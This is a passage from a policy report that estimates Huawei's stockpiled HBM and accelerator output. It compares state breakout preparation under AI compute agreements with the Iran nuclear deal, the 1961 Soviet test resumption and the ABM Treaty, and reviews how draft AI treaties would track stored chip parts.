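| Epoch AI's, without memory obtained in 2025 | 10.4 million | 7.6 million | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| The same, with memory obtained in 2025 | 10.4 million | 6.1 million | 4.3 million | 430,000 |
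| China bought only 10 million stacks | 8 million | 7.6 million | 0.4 million | 40,000 |
| Huawei received all 13 million | 13 million | 7.6 million | 5.4 million | 540,000 |
| 70% of packages work | 10.4 million | 8.7 million | 1.7 million | 150,000 |
| SemiAnalysis's output for all of 2024 and 2025 | 10.4 million | 9.8 million | 0.6 million | About 60,000 |

The last row matters because Epoch AI subtracts only the memory used from late 2024 onward. Chinese companies had been buying since early that year, and some of the memory they bought probably went straight into accelerators. The row counts all of Huawei's 2024 shipments as 910Bs and uses SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2025 shipments.

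The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the size of the purchases. If Huawei made as many accelerators as Epoch AI estimates, it must have received at least roughly 6 million foreign stacks before the controls, even with a generous allowance for memory obtained later. The figure of 13 million could still be several million too high.

### Why output did not collapse in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its foreign HBM by the end of the year. It would then depend on CXMT, whose 2 million stacks would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They thought China's logic fabs could supply dies for more than 5 million. On this forecast, the memory shortage would cut Huawei's possible output by more than nine-tenths.

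Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is about five times higher. The table splits this estimate by memory source and shows each group's share of computing power and memory bandwidth, calculated from the specifications Epoch AI gives.

| Accelerator and memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power | Share of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR with slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 | 43% | 31% |
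| 910C with stored HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | 39% | 36% |
| 950DT with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% | 25% |
| 950DT with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% | 8% |

The 950PR accounts for more than 60% of the difference between the forecast and the later estimate. Most of the rest comes from stored memory that Patel and colleagues expected to be gone. They had dismissed slower memory, partly because they thought it unsuitable for running models at large scale.

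Huawei found a use for slower memory by dividing the work of running a model between two accelerators. A model first processes the user's whole request, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. It then writes the answer piece by piece and rereads its weights at every step, so memory bandwidth matters much more. Huawei built the 950PR for processing the request and the 950DT for writing the answer. Both use the same logic die, but the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT's.

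Nobody outside Huawei has confirmed what the 950PR's memory is. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a type of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the low-power DRAM in phones, because it is slow and a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM. It might also be a custom design from CXMT. The figure of 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans and isn't a count of finished accelerators.

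This substitution should make treaty designers less confident that a shortage of HBM would stop a withdrawing state. Huawei intends the 950DT for training, but a state might be able to do some of its training on 950PRs. Training on existing text requires a lot of arithmetic per byte read from memory, so slow memory would hinder it less than it hinders generating answers. Slow memory would hinder reinforcement learning more, because the model has to generate large amounts of text during training.

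### Why the stored HBM did not fit the newer accelerator

Most of Huawei's leftover memory stacks had too little capacity for the 950DT. They were HBM2E, with eight layers and 16 gigabytes each. The 950DT has room for only four stacks, so each must hold 24 gigabytes in the smaller 96-gigabyte version and 36 gigabytes in the full 144-gigabyte version.

Speed is an even larger obstacle. The 950DT needs about 1 terabyte per second from each of its four stacks to reach 4 terabytes per second, while the 910C gets about 0.4 terabytes per second from each of its eight stacks. Even if the old stacks had fitted physically, four of them would have given the 950DT 1.6 terabytes per second, the same as a 950PR, and 64 gigabytes of memory, half as much as a 950PR.

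Epoch AI assigns all the leftover HBM2E to the 910C, which Huawei could continue to make only while it had suitable logic dies. It probably had plenty, since Patel and colleagues estimated that the logic capacity available in 2025 could have supported 1.175 million Ascends, 370,000 more than they expected Huawei to finish. Huawei could have put the dies it couldn't use in 2025 into 910Cs in 2026. Old memory would have been almost worthless to a state that had switched its whole logic supply to a newer design.

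Patel and colleagues blame a shortage of HBM in 2025 for those leftover dies, but Epoch AI calculates that Huawei ended the year with at least 2.8 million stacks. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei was either saving memory for 2026 or short of something else, such as packaging capacity. A shortage of HBM would mean that either the stockpile was smaller than 13 million stacks or other companies owned more of it.

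Huawei is also changing its chip designs faster. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the company plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, only months after the 950DT. Huawei may therefore have little time to use memory bought for one Ascend model before it moves on to the next.

### China's own HBM

Estimates of Chinese HBM production in 2026 differ by more than a factor of four. Patel and colleagues estimate 2 million stacks from CXMT alone, while AI Frontiers estimates 7 million for the whole country. Epoch AI doesn't give a national total in stacks, but its assumptions imply about 1.5 million from CXMT and XMC together. At 80% yield, Huawei's 240,000 950DTs need 1.2 million stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei receives three-quarters of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as large as CXMT's.

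These stacks are larger than the ones Huawei stored, so the estimates aren't exactly comparable. Epoch AI's count of Chinese stacks is lower, but their total capacity is about 15% more than that of 2 million 16-gigabyte stacks.

The estimates depend on how quickly CXMT converts its lines to HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT's monthly HBM wafer starts will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes a new wafer takes five months to become a finished product, so most of the increase during 2026 comes too late to add to that year's accelerator production.

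Reports from late 2026 make 7 million look far too high. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, a trial stage before full manufacturing, and suggested that mass production could follow in 2027.

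Two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that only 20–30% of the company's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, October 28, 2026). CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

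At those yields, CXMT needs roughly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same amount of usable memory. Its willingness to start anyway suggests its customers had few alternatives. In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) said that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. If that is right, even an estimate of 1.5 million stacks may be too high for 2026.

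A shortfall would affect the 950DT most. Without the 240,000 units that Epoch AI expects to contain Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 1.26 million accelerators, or 760,000 H100-equivalents. The 910Cs made from stored memory would then provide about 45% of the remaining computing power.

Downing also noted that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming who made it, so some of the 950DT's memory could come from a supplier that these estimates miss. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei will present a later-generation design in February 2027 with twice the data-connection density of current Korean products, but it isn't known how close the design is to production.

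### Prices after the stocks ran down

Chinese accelerator prices rose in 2026 as memory became scarcer. Reuters reported on September 10 that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for a 950DT. That was 20–50% more than two months earlier and nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed. The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000.

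Reuters' sources reported similar price increases at Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. Cambricon replied that it had not announced any price increase, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. That is consistent with Reuters' report, because its sources were describing private quotes. Popa (2026) adds in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as its supply of chips tightened.

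Huawei's two newest accelerators, the 950PR and 950DT, use the same logic die, but the 950DT costs about 170,000 yuan ($25,000) more. At Epoch AI's figure of $15 per gigabyte, the 950DT's memory would cost only about $2,200. The price gap also reflects Huawei's profit and whatever customers will pay for a newer product, so it does not measure memory costs alone, but it is hard to explain without a severe shortage of HBM.

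Huawei also gained from storing memory as prices rose. The price of a 910C rose by about $3,000 in 2026. The eight stacks of HBM in each one had cost less than $2,000, at the prices used earlier for memory bought in 2024. A company could therefore hold a large stock of HBM purely for profit.

The 910C was still for sale in September, which fits Epoch AI's view that Huawei had memory left in 2026, though the units on sale could have been made in 2025. That month a Huawei chairman said capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese television report. Huawei also cut the maximum size of its planned Atlas 960 system from 15,488 accelerators to 4,096, which experts linked to limited production and limited HBM. In late November, TechNode described China's foreign HBM supplies as diminishing, so some of the stock may have remained.

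### How much time the stocks bought

Huawei used about 7 million stacks of memory in 2025. At that rate, its stockpile of 10.4 million could sustain production for about a year and a half, but the time it saved Huawei depends on how soon the company could have made similar accelerators without it.

If Huawei had waited for Chinese HBM, it would have reached its 2025 level of production in about 2027, assuming that CXMT's wafer starts grow steadily between the year-end figures above and its yields improve. Huawei's finished accelerators from 2025 contain about 90 million gigabytes of memory, roughly four times the 23 million in the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects to use Chinese HBM in 2026. With steady growth, about 3.6 times as many CXMT wafers will contribute to accelerators in 2027 as in 2026. Huawei's share of them will be slightly smaller, but better yields should help make up the difference.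 The stored memory therefore put Huawei roughly two years ahead, though the lead could be closer to three years if CXMT's yields stay as low as Reuters reported.

The lead from the stockpiled HBM shrinks to about a year if slower memory counts as a substitute. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR, which uses slower memory, by the first quarter of 2026, and its planned output for the year is close to the total for 2025. The stockpile also gave Huawei better accelerators for training in the meantime, since the 910C has twice the 950PR's bandwidth and about one and a half times its computing power.

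If CXMT had delivered as forecast, stockpiled memory would have saved a government that wanted only one cluster less than two years. A cluster of a hundred CloudMatrix systems needs 384,000 stacks, about a quarter of the 2026 output that Epoch AI's assumptions imply. But CXMT was still preparing for limited HBM3E production in late October, so a state relying on it might not have finished the cluster by the end of 2026. With stockpiled memory, Huawei could have supplied the cluster early in 2025. In the earlier formula, this gain comes mostly from covering a long shortfall in new memory, rather than from the extra few months that HBM takes to make compared with logic dies.

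Huawei needed the TSMC dies as well as the memory. Patel and colleagues believe that its output would have been much lower in 2024 and 2025 without the dies. SMIC could have replaced many of them by giving up phone chips, but no Chinese company could have replaced the HBM in 2025. The memory therefore probably saved more time, but we can't tell from estimates of total output how much each stock contributed, because almost every accelerator needed both.

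The production figures also can't show how Huawei would have behaved without a stockpile. It might have designed an accelerator for slower memory sooner, paid more for smuggled HBM or pressed the government to speed up CXMT. Reuters' sources say CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, while foreign memory was still arriving, so the stockpile didn't remove the incentive to build a domestic supply, though it may have weakened it. Chinese AI companies might also have bought more from Nvidia, leaving the country with more computing power and Huawei with less. A saving of one to two years is a reasonable estimate for Huawei's production, but uncertainty about these alternatives is at least as large as uncertainty about the number of HBM stacks.

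The stored memory mattered a good deal for China as a whole. The 910Bs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's stock calculation, including the last 280,000, would provide about 820,000 H100-equivalents. Two separate analyses published by ChinaTalk estimated China's total at about 2.8 million, though the writers were confident in that figure only to within a factor of ten. If the total is accurate, the stockpile accounted for the equivalent of almost 30% of it.

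Much less of this hardware may have gone into training. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's accelerators. Huawei's software has probably improved since, but a withdrawing state would have to solve such problems before it could turn its stored parts into a working training cluster. It could do much of that work in advance on accelerators the agreement allowed, if inspectors let it run training software on them.

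## What states stored before leaving or breaking earlier arms agreements

The clearest earlier example of negotiators planning for breakout is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States, Russia and China. The US wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, and one of its main tools was a limit on the uranium Iran could store.

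### Iran's enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that bombs and most reactors need. Centrifuges raise that share to 3–5% for power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Most of the work comes early, because a plant has to process a lot of natural uranium to concentrate the little uranium-235 in it. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium enriched to 3.67% has already had nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. Uranium at 20% has had about 90% of that work, and uranium at 60% has had about 98%.

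A country with a large stock of low-enriched uranium can skip most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. In the White House's *Background Conference Call on Iran* (2015), US officials defined breakout time as the time needed to accumulate the material for one nuclear explosive, not counting the time to build the weapon. They said Iran held roughly 10,000 kilograms of enriched uranium. The nuclear deal would cut that to 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years, and require Iran to dilute the rest or sell it abroad.

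Iran also had to run fewer centrifuges. About 9,900 were enriching uranium before the deal, according to *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center. The deal allowed 5,060.

A rough calculation shows the effect of each limit separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its planning figure for one bomb, which is about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Making that much takes about 740 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%. The cap was 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and that amount of gas contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. Iran could hold little more than a quarter of what one bomb required. The table assumes that each centrifuge does 0.9 standard units of enrichment work a year and that the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235.

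| Uranium at 3.67% in store | Breakout time with 9,900 centrifuges | Breakout time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 740 kg or more | 2.6 months | 5.1 months |
| 202.8 kg (the cap) | 6.0 months | 11.6 months |

The results are close to the official figures. In a 2016 statement reproduced by The Iran Primer, President Obama said that the deal had extended Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, and that Iran had shipped out 98% of its enriched uranium. In this calculation, capping the stock added slightly more time than removing centrifuges, and neither measure alone would have extended breakout time to a year.

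The deal does not explicitly require the one-year target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*. The negotiators converted the target into limits on kilograms and numbers of machines, which inspectors could check.

### Counting centrifuge parts

The text annexed to UN Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015) also covered centrifuge parts. Iran had to declare every rotor tube, the cylinder that spins inside a centrifuge, and every bellows, the flexible joint between tubes. For 20 years, inspectors could count and number these parts, including those inside working machines. Iran also had to declare the equipment that made them, so the IAEA could monitor it.

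Under its nuclear deal, Iran kept its surplus centrifuges in monitored storage at Natanz. It could take one out only to replace a broken machine, and only after the IAEA confirmed the failure. It could make new centrifuges of the oldest type only if its spares fell to 500, and then no faster than machines were breaking. The deal tied the size of the reserve to a measured need, which is harder to exaggerate than a company's fear of shortages.

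The rules for newer centrifuges were looser. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make and store up to 200 a year of each of two advanced types. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, objected that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first phase of the deal ended. The deal already partly addressed this problem by requiring Iran to make these machines without rotors until the end of the tenth year. Iran could have stored 800 incomplete centrifuges by then, but they would have been useless without rotors, which inspectors were counting separately. An AI agreement could similarly let a state hold memory but not the matching dies or substrates.

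Known expiry dates make this kind of preparation easier. Finke notes that AI developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing for its end, and that the parties might have to amend its limits to prevent this.

### What happened after the US withdrew

President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018. Iran stayed in the deal for another year and then abandoned its commitments in steps. On July 1, 2019, the IAEA found that Iran had exceeded the cap on its enriched uranium stockpile by 2.2 kilograms. The later figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium* and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

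| Date | Enriched uranium | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2019 | 205.0 kg | 1% over |
| March 2020 report | 1,020 kg | 5 times |
| June 2020 report | 1,571 kg | 8 times |
| June 13, 2025 (estimate) | 9,874.9 kg | 49 times |

By March 2020, about eight months after passing the cap, Iran had more than the 740 kilograms needed for one bomb. Other governments could follow the increase because inspectors were still reporting it.

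Iran's 2025 total was probably much larger than its stock before the deal, although the reported figures look similar. The IAEA's reports in 2015 gave the weight of the gas, so the earlier 10,000 kilograms would have contained only about 6,800 kilograms of uranium. The new stock was also far more dangerous because it included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

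Iran stopped meeting its commitments under the deal altogether in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. The IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran was making, and says it can never restore that record. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. A year later, in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stock. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that in November inspectors still did not know the exact location of a plant Iran had declared at Isfahan.

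The US left the Iran nuclear deal before Iran had built up a store of uranium. Because the deal capped Iran's stock, Iran had to start accumulating from a low level. The deal therefore offers evidence of how much warning a limit on stocks can provide, but not of how a state prepares its own withdrawal.

Iran's stockpile was also easier to reverse than the knowledge Iran gained while building it. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* argues that Iran could dilute its uranium and remove centrifuges, but that its experience with 60% enrichment and advanced machines might have made a one-year breakout time impossible to restore. Similarly, a state that learned to train large models on its own accelerators would keep that skill even if it later surrendered its parts.

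### How far uranium resembles accelerator parts

Among AI parts, stockpiled logic dies are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because the slow work is already done. Stockpiled HBM is more like stored centrifuge rotors, which can't enrich uranium until someone builds them into centrifuges.

Uranium is much simpler to limit than memory stacks. It stays useful for longer than any treaty will last, and a kilogram at a given enrichment level can go into almost any plant or weapon. An inspector who knows the weight, enrichment and chemical form of a stock can calculate how much enrichment work remains. A count of memory stacks is much less informative because stacks fit only certain accelerators and go out of date, so the threat from a given number of them may shrink over time.

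Commercial demand is a larger difference. Iran had little civilian need for enriched uranium, so a cap below one bomb's worth caused it little disruption. A similar cap on HBM would stop ordinary production. Under Epoch AI's middle assumptions, Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of HBM in January 2026. Even at $1,000 a stack, that would be 1.4 million stacks, more than three times the 384,000 needed for a hundred CloudMatrix systems.

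Uranium in approved fuel assemblies did not count toward the deal's 300-kilogram limit, provided that Iran could not readily turn it back into gas. A similar exception might work for memory already bonded into a permitted accelerator, which is also hard to reuse. Inspectors could count that memory with the accelerator and apply a limit only to loose stacks.

### The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961

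In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They signed no treaty, so there were no inspectors and no notice period. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the US free to resume but promised to announce any tests in advance. The Soviet government said it would not resume unless the Western powers did.

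On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and it exploded the first bomb two days later. By November 4 it had carried out 59 tests, almost one a day, according to the list Russia published after the Cold War. The test on October 30 had a yield of about 50 megatons and remains the largest explosion people have caused.

No country could have organized such a series in two days. President Kennedy said in a speech on March 2, 1962, that the Soviet Union had been preparing secretly for many months. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the largest bomb, gives a later date in his *Memoirs* (1990). He recalls that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the leading weapons scientists about the decision at a meeting on July 10, 53 days before the first test.

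These accounts are compatible if the laboratories kept designing weapons throughout the moratorium, which nothing prevented them from doing. Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, who also worked on the 50-megaton bomb, explained in *Moscow's Biggest Bomb* (1994) that the bomb's designers could use a casing left over from an earlier project. The Soviet Union already had test sites, bombers and a large supply of nuclear material. Neither account lists the devices that were ready in July, so it is uncertain how much of the speed came from finished bombs and how much from trained teams.

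American monitoring was aimed instead at secret testing. In the summer of 1961, a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky examined whether the Soviet Union might be testing secretly and found no proof either way. Its question did not cover open preparation for an announced test series. Modern test-ban monitoring has the same gap. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes it as mainly a network of sensors for the sound waves and particles that explosions produce. Such a network can detect a test within hours but cannot detect a bomb stored in a warehouse.

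### How the US caught up and stayed ready

The US carried out an underground test on September 15, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. It did not test in the atmosphere until April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had.

Only part of that delay was technical. Kennedy was reluctant to resume atmospheric tests and did not publicly order preparations until November 2. He also needed British permission to use Christmas Island in the Pacific. The US resumed atmospheric testing less than six months after the November order. A government deciding how to respond to an AI breakout might hesitate in the same way, so its response could take longer than its engineers need.

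In his March 1962 speech, Kennedy argued that the US could not stay ready to test nuclear weapons during another uninspected moratorium. He said good scientists would not spend years preparing experiments that might never take place, and laboratories could not remain on permanent standby. He implied that a closed society could stay ready more easily.

Yet the US adopted a form of standby the following year. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the US wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The treaty banned all other tests. To win the support of the US military chiefs, Kennedy accepted four safeguards: a continuing underground test program, strong weapons laboratories, better monitoring of other countries, and the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly.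 The US kept Johnston Atoll in the Pacific available for such tests until 1993, when Congress stopped paying for it. Underground testing helped solve Kennedy's staffing problem because it gave the scientists real experiments to work on.

An AI agreement that let companies keep running models and making some accelerators would likewise keep engineers in practice. The 1961 case suggests that this practice matters as much as the stockpiled parts.

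The comparison is weaker on speed. The Soviet Union could explode a finished bomb two days after its announcement, but a state that had stored only memory and switches would still need months to make its accelerators. Preparations for nuclear tests also took place inside closed state facilities, whereas a state that imports HBM has foreign suppliers whose sales records could reveal its stockpiling.

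The Soviet Union gained data from each nuclear test, and a single explosion had immediate political effects. By contrast, a partly built cluster may be of little use for frontier training, so other parties would still have some time to respond after the first accelerators were ready.

### Suspicions under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was meant to prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against nuclear missiles. After a 1974 amendment, each could have one defended area with up to 100 interceptors. The treaty also banned providing a "base" for a nationwide defense, so it covered some kinds of preparation. But its numerical limit applied only to interceptors at launch sites, not to those in storage.

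Either party to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. In the 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union would build up radars and interceptors until it could leave the treaty and quickly deploy a nationwide defense. Even a temporary Soviet lead seemed dangerous because such a defense might have weakened the US ability to retaliate.

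Their strongest evidence was a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites found in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. This one stood far inland and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Large radars took years to build, so a government planning a rapid deployment would have had to start with them.

The Soviet Union also had a smaller system with movable radars. The Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* (1985) warned that the Soviets could build sites for it in months rather than years. Soviet factories were also producing new interceptors for the permitted defense around Moscow, and outsiders could not tell how many extra ones they might make. In February 1985, the Reagan administration concluded that these activities together suggested the Soviet Union "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory."

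US intelligence officials were more cautious about the timing. That June, Robert Gates and Lawrence Gershwin told the Senate that the Soviet Union could extend its defenses to important targets on both sides of the Urals by the early 1990s, so even the "rapid" breakout in this debate would have taken at least five years. They added that Soviet leaders would have to consider how the US and its allies would respond.

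Critics doubted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was meant to direct interceptors. Few Western experts believed the Soviet claim that it would track objects in space, but its location suited it to warning of missiles launched from submarines in the Pacific. Three US congressmen visited in 1987 and found an unfinished building with no apparent protection against a nuclear attack. The Reagan administration also had a motive to stress the threat, because it was promoting a missile-defense program that the treaty restricted.

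In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on the papers of a Soviet official, describes the radar as an early-warning station that planners put inland because building in the far north would have cost more, so its purpose was not the one US officials had feared. Moscow's new interceptors entered full service only in 1995, and the movable system never did. No published evidence shows a large hidden store of interceptors.

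President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the US would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty lapsed on June 13, 2002. Two days later, workers broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, on a site that contractors had started clearing the previous summer. The first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004. Although the withdrawal was lawful and public, the early preparations saved only a little time, because the US still had to build the silos and finish the interceptors.

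### What the missile-defense case offers an AI inspector

If an agreement counts interceptors only at launch sites, or accelerators only in data centers, a state can obey the limit while it collects the means to exceed it. The ABM debate also suggests monitoring the part of the system that takes longest to build. Interceptors could be hidden in a warehouse, but they were of little use without radars, which satellites could photograph years before the radars worked. For an AI cluster, the equivalents are packaging plants, large buildings and power supplies.

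Stocks of AI parts are less revealing than a radar in a prohibited location, because a state can build them up openly for permitted work. The memory for a hundred CloudMatrix systems would fit in an ordinary storeroom, where no satellite could see it. Baker describes treaties of the ABM generation as relying on satellites and presumably spies, and a similar arrangement for AI parts would miss most of the stocks that matter.

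A mistaken suspicion could also do serious harm. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years and strengthened the American case for abandoning the limits, although the Soviet Union was not about to deploy a nationwide defense. A stockpile of HBM could be misread in the same way, since companies also store it in case of shortages. Inspectors who could enter the store and read the purchase contracts might settle such a dispute in weeks. If they could only watch from outside, the other parties would have to decide how to respond without knowing what the stockpile was for.

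## How draft AI agreements would limit and count stored parts

The most detailed draft AI agreements would track new AI chips from the fab to the data center, but they contain few rules about parts stored in warehouses. Talks between governments are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They will also create a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

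Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, two proposals deal with the supply of parts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, listed dozens of ways to check compliance and estimated how soon each could work. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, designed a "Pause Button" for large training runs and took most of its mechanisms from that list. Koopmanschap also co-wrote the comparison of eight proposals, so much of this work comes from a few people who appear on several of the papers. If they all leave something out, probably nobody has worked on it yet.

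### What the drafts would monitor

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would have a technical body monitor chip production, from the fabrication of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through testing, packaging and assembly, until each new AI chip reached a declared data center. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An annex, not yet written, would define these activities precisely.

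The same article would let the agreement's Executive Council cap each party's yearly production of AI chips. The cap would allow for replacements and modest growth while preventing a stockpile that could speed up a breakout. But the cap would apply only to AI chips, which the draft defines as circuits designed mainly for AI computation. Memory stacks do no computation, so a party could comply with the cap while continuing to make and stockpile them.

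The cap is also optional. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus, so either could block a cap on its own production. The parties could prevent such a veto by writing the cap into the treaty at the start.

Memory sales are another gap. The draft doesn't restrict trade in non-AI chips between parties, and HBM would probably count as one. Inspectors would see an HBM stack leave a South Korean factory, but the draft doesn't clearly require anyone to record where it went next.

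The rules on chipmaking equipment are much stricter. Even a sale between two parties would need the Council's consent, and the Council would consider the risk of the buyer withdrawing. This would limit the stockpiling of tools. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a production line can keep adding chips for much longer.

Under the draft, a broken or surplus AI chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its components, including memory, without permission. A cluster of AI chips would need monitoring if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, as much as 16 H100s. But a warehouse could hold any number of loose memory stacks without counting as a cluster, even though 80 of Huawei's stored 16-gigabyte stacks would hold that much memory.

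Scher and Thiergart's proposal comes closest to a system for tracking parts. Companies would document every transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. Inspectors would audit inventories at fabs, and intelligence agencies would watch for large purchases of chips and other data center components. Scher and Thiergart thought fab inspections and financial monitoring could start within a year, while tracking raw materials and component parts would take one to three years. They had low confidence in these estimates and assumed political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks.

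The supply registry proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would record how many AI chips each manufacturer made and who bought them. Inspectors would compare the entries with fab logs, customs records and buyers' purchase data, sometimes in surprise audits. A second registry would cover the tools and materials needed to make chips, including equipment for producing HBM but not the finished HBM stacks. Governments could also adjust production quotas in response to existing hardware stockpiles. This approach is modeled on the US system for controlled drugs, in which the government sets yearly quotas based on expected legitimate need.

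Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the option of stopping production, arguing that parties could halt any fab they could not track and, in the worst case, all production of new AI chips. That would work well against a state that had not yet stockpiled parts, but it would not affect memory already in a warehouse and could even make that memory more valuable. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only those by Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues include production caps.

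### Substrates and networking parts

None of these texts lists substrates among the things to track. Scher and colleagues refer to "key inputs to chip production," so substrates could be added to their annex without changing the treaty. The reason to add them is that each substrate fits one package, so a large store is evidence of its owner's plans.

Networking equipment gets more attention, but mostly when it is already in use. Scher and colleagues define it as AI hardware, and owners would have to list the connections between the chips in each declared cluster within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, with updates at least every 90 days. The list would not include spare switches in storage, even though these would help a state undo the draft's bandwidth limits on permitted chips.

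| Text | HBM | Logic dies | Substrates | Networking parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitored at fabrication | Monitored at fabrication | Not named | Registered in declared clusters; spares not covered |
| Scher and Thiergart | Custody records for components in general | Inventory audits at fabs | Not named | Bandwidth limits; monitoring of large purchases |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Register of production equipment | Registry of AI chip output and sales | Not named | Bandwidth limits |
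| Koopmanschap and Barten | Monitoring or halting of the main producers | Tracking from fabrication | Not named | Bandwidth limits |

Stored switches may matter less in the future. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research by Google DeepMind in which a large training run needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. If the method works for the largest models, a withdrawing state could manage with fewer switches. Bandwidth limits would then be a weak safeguard even against a state that had stored no switches.

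### Terms of withdrawal

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year, the state would have to help the other parties certify that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. It would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), such as chipmaking equipment. Stored high-bandwidth memory and dies would fit that description, but the draft doesn't mention them.

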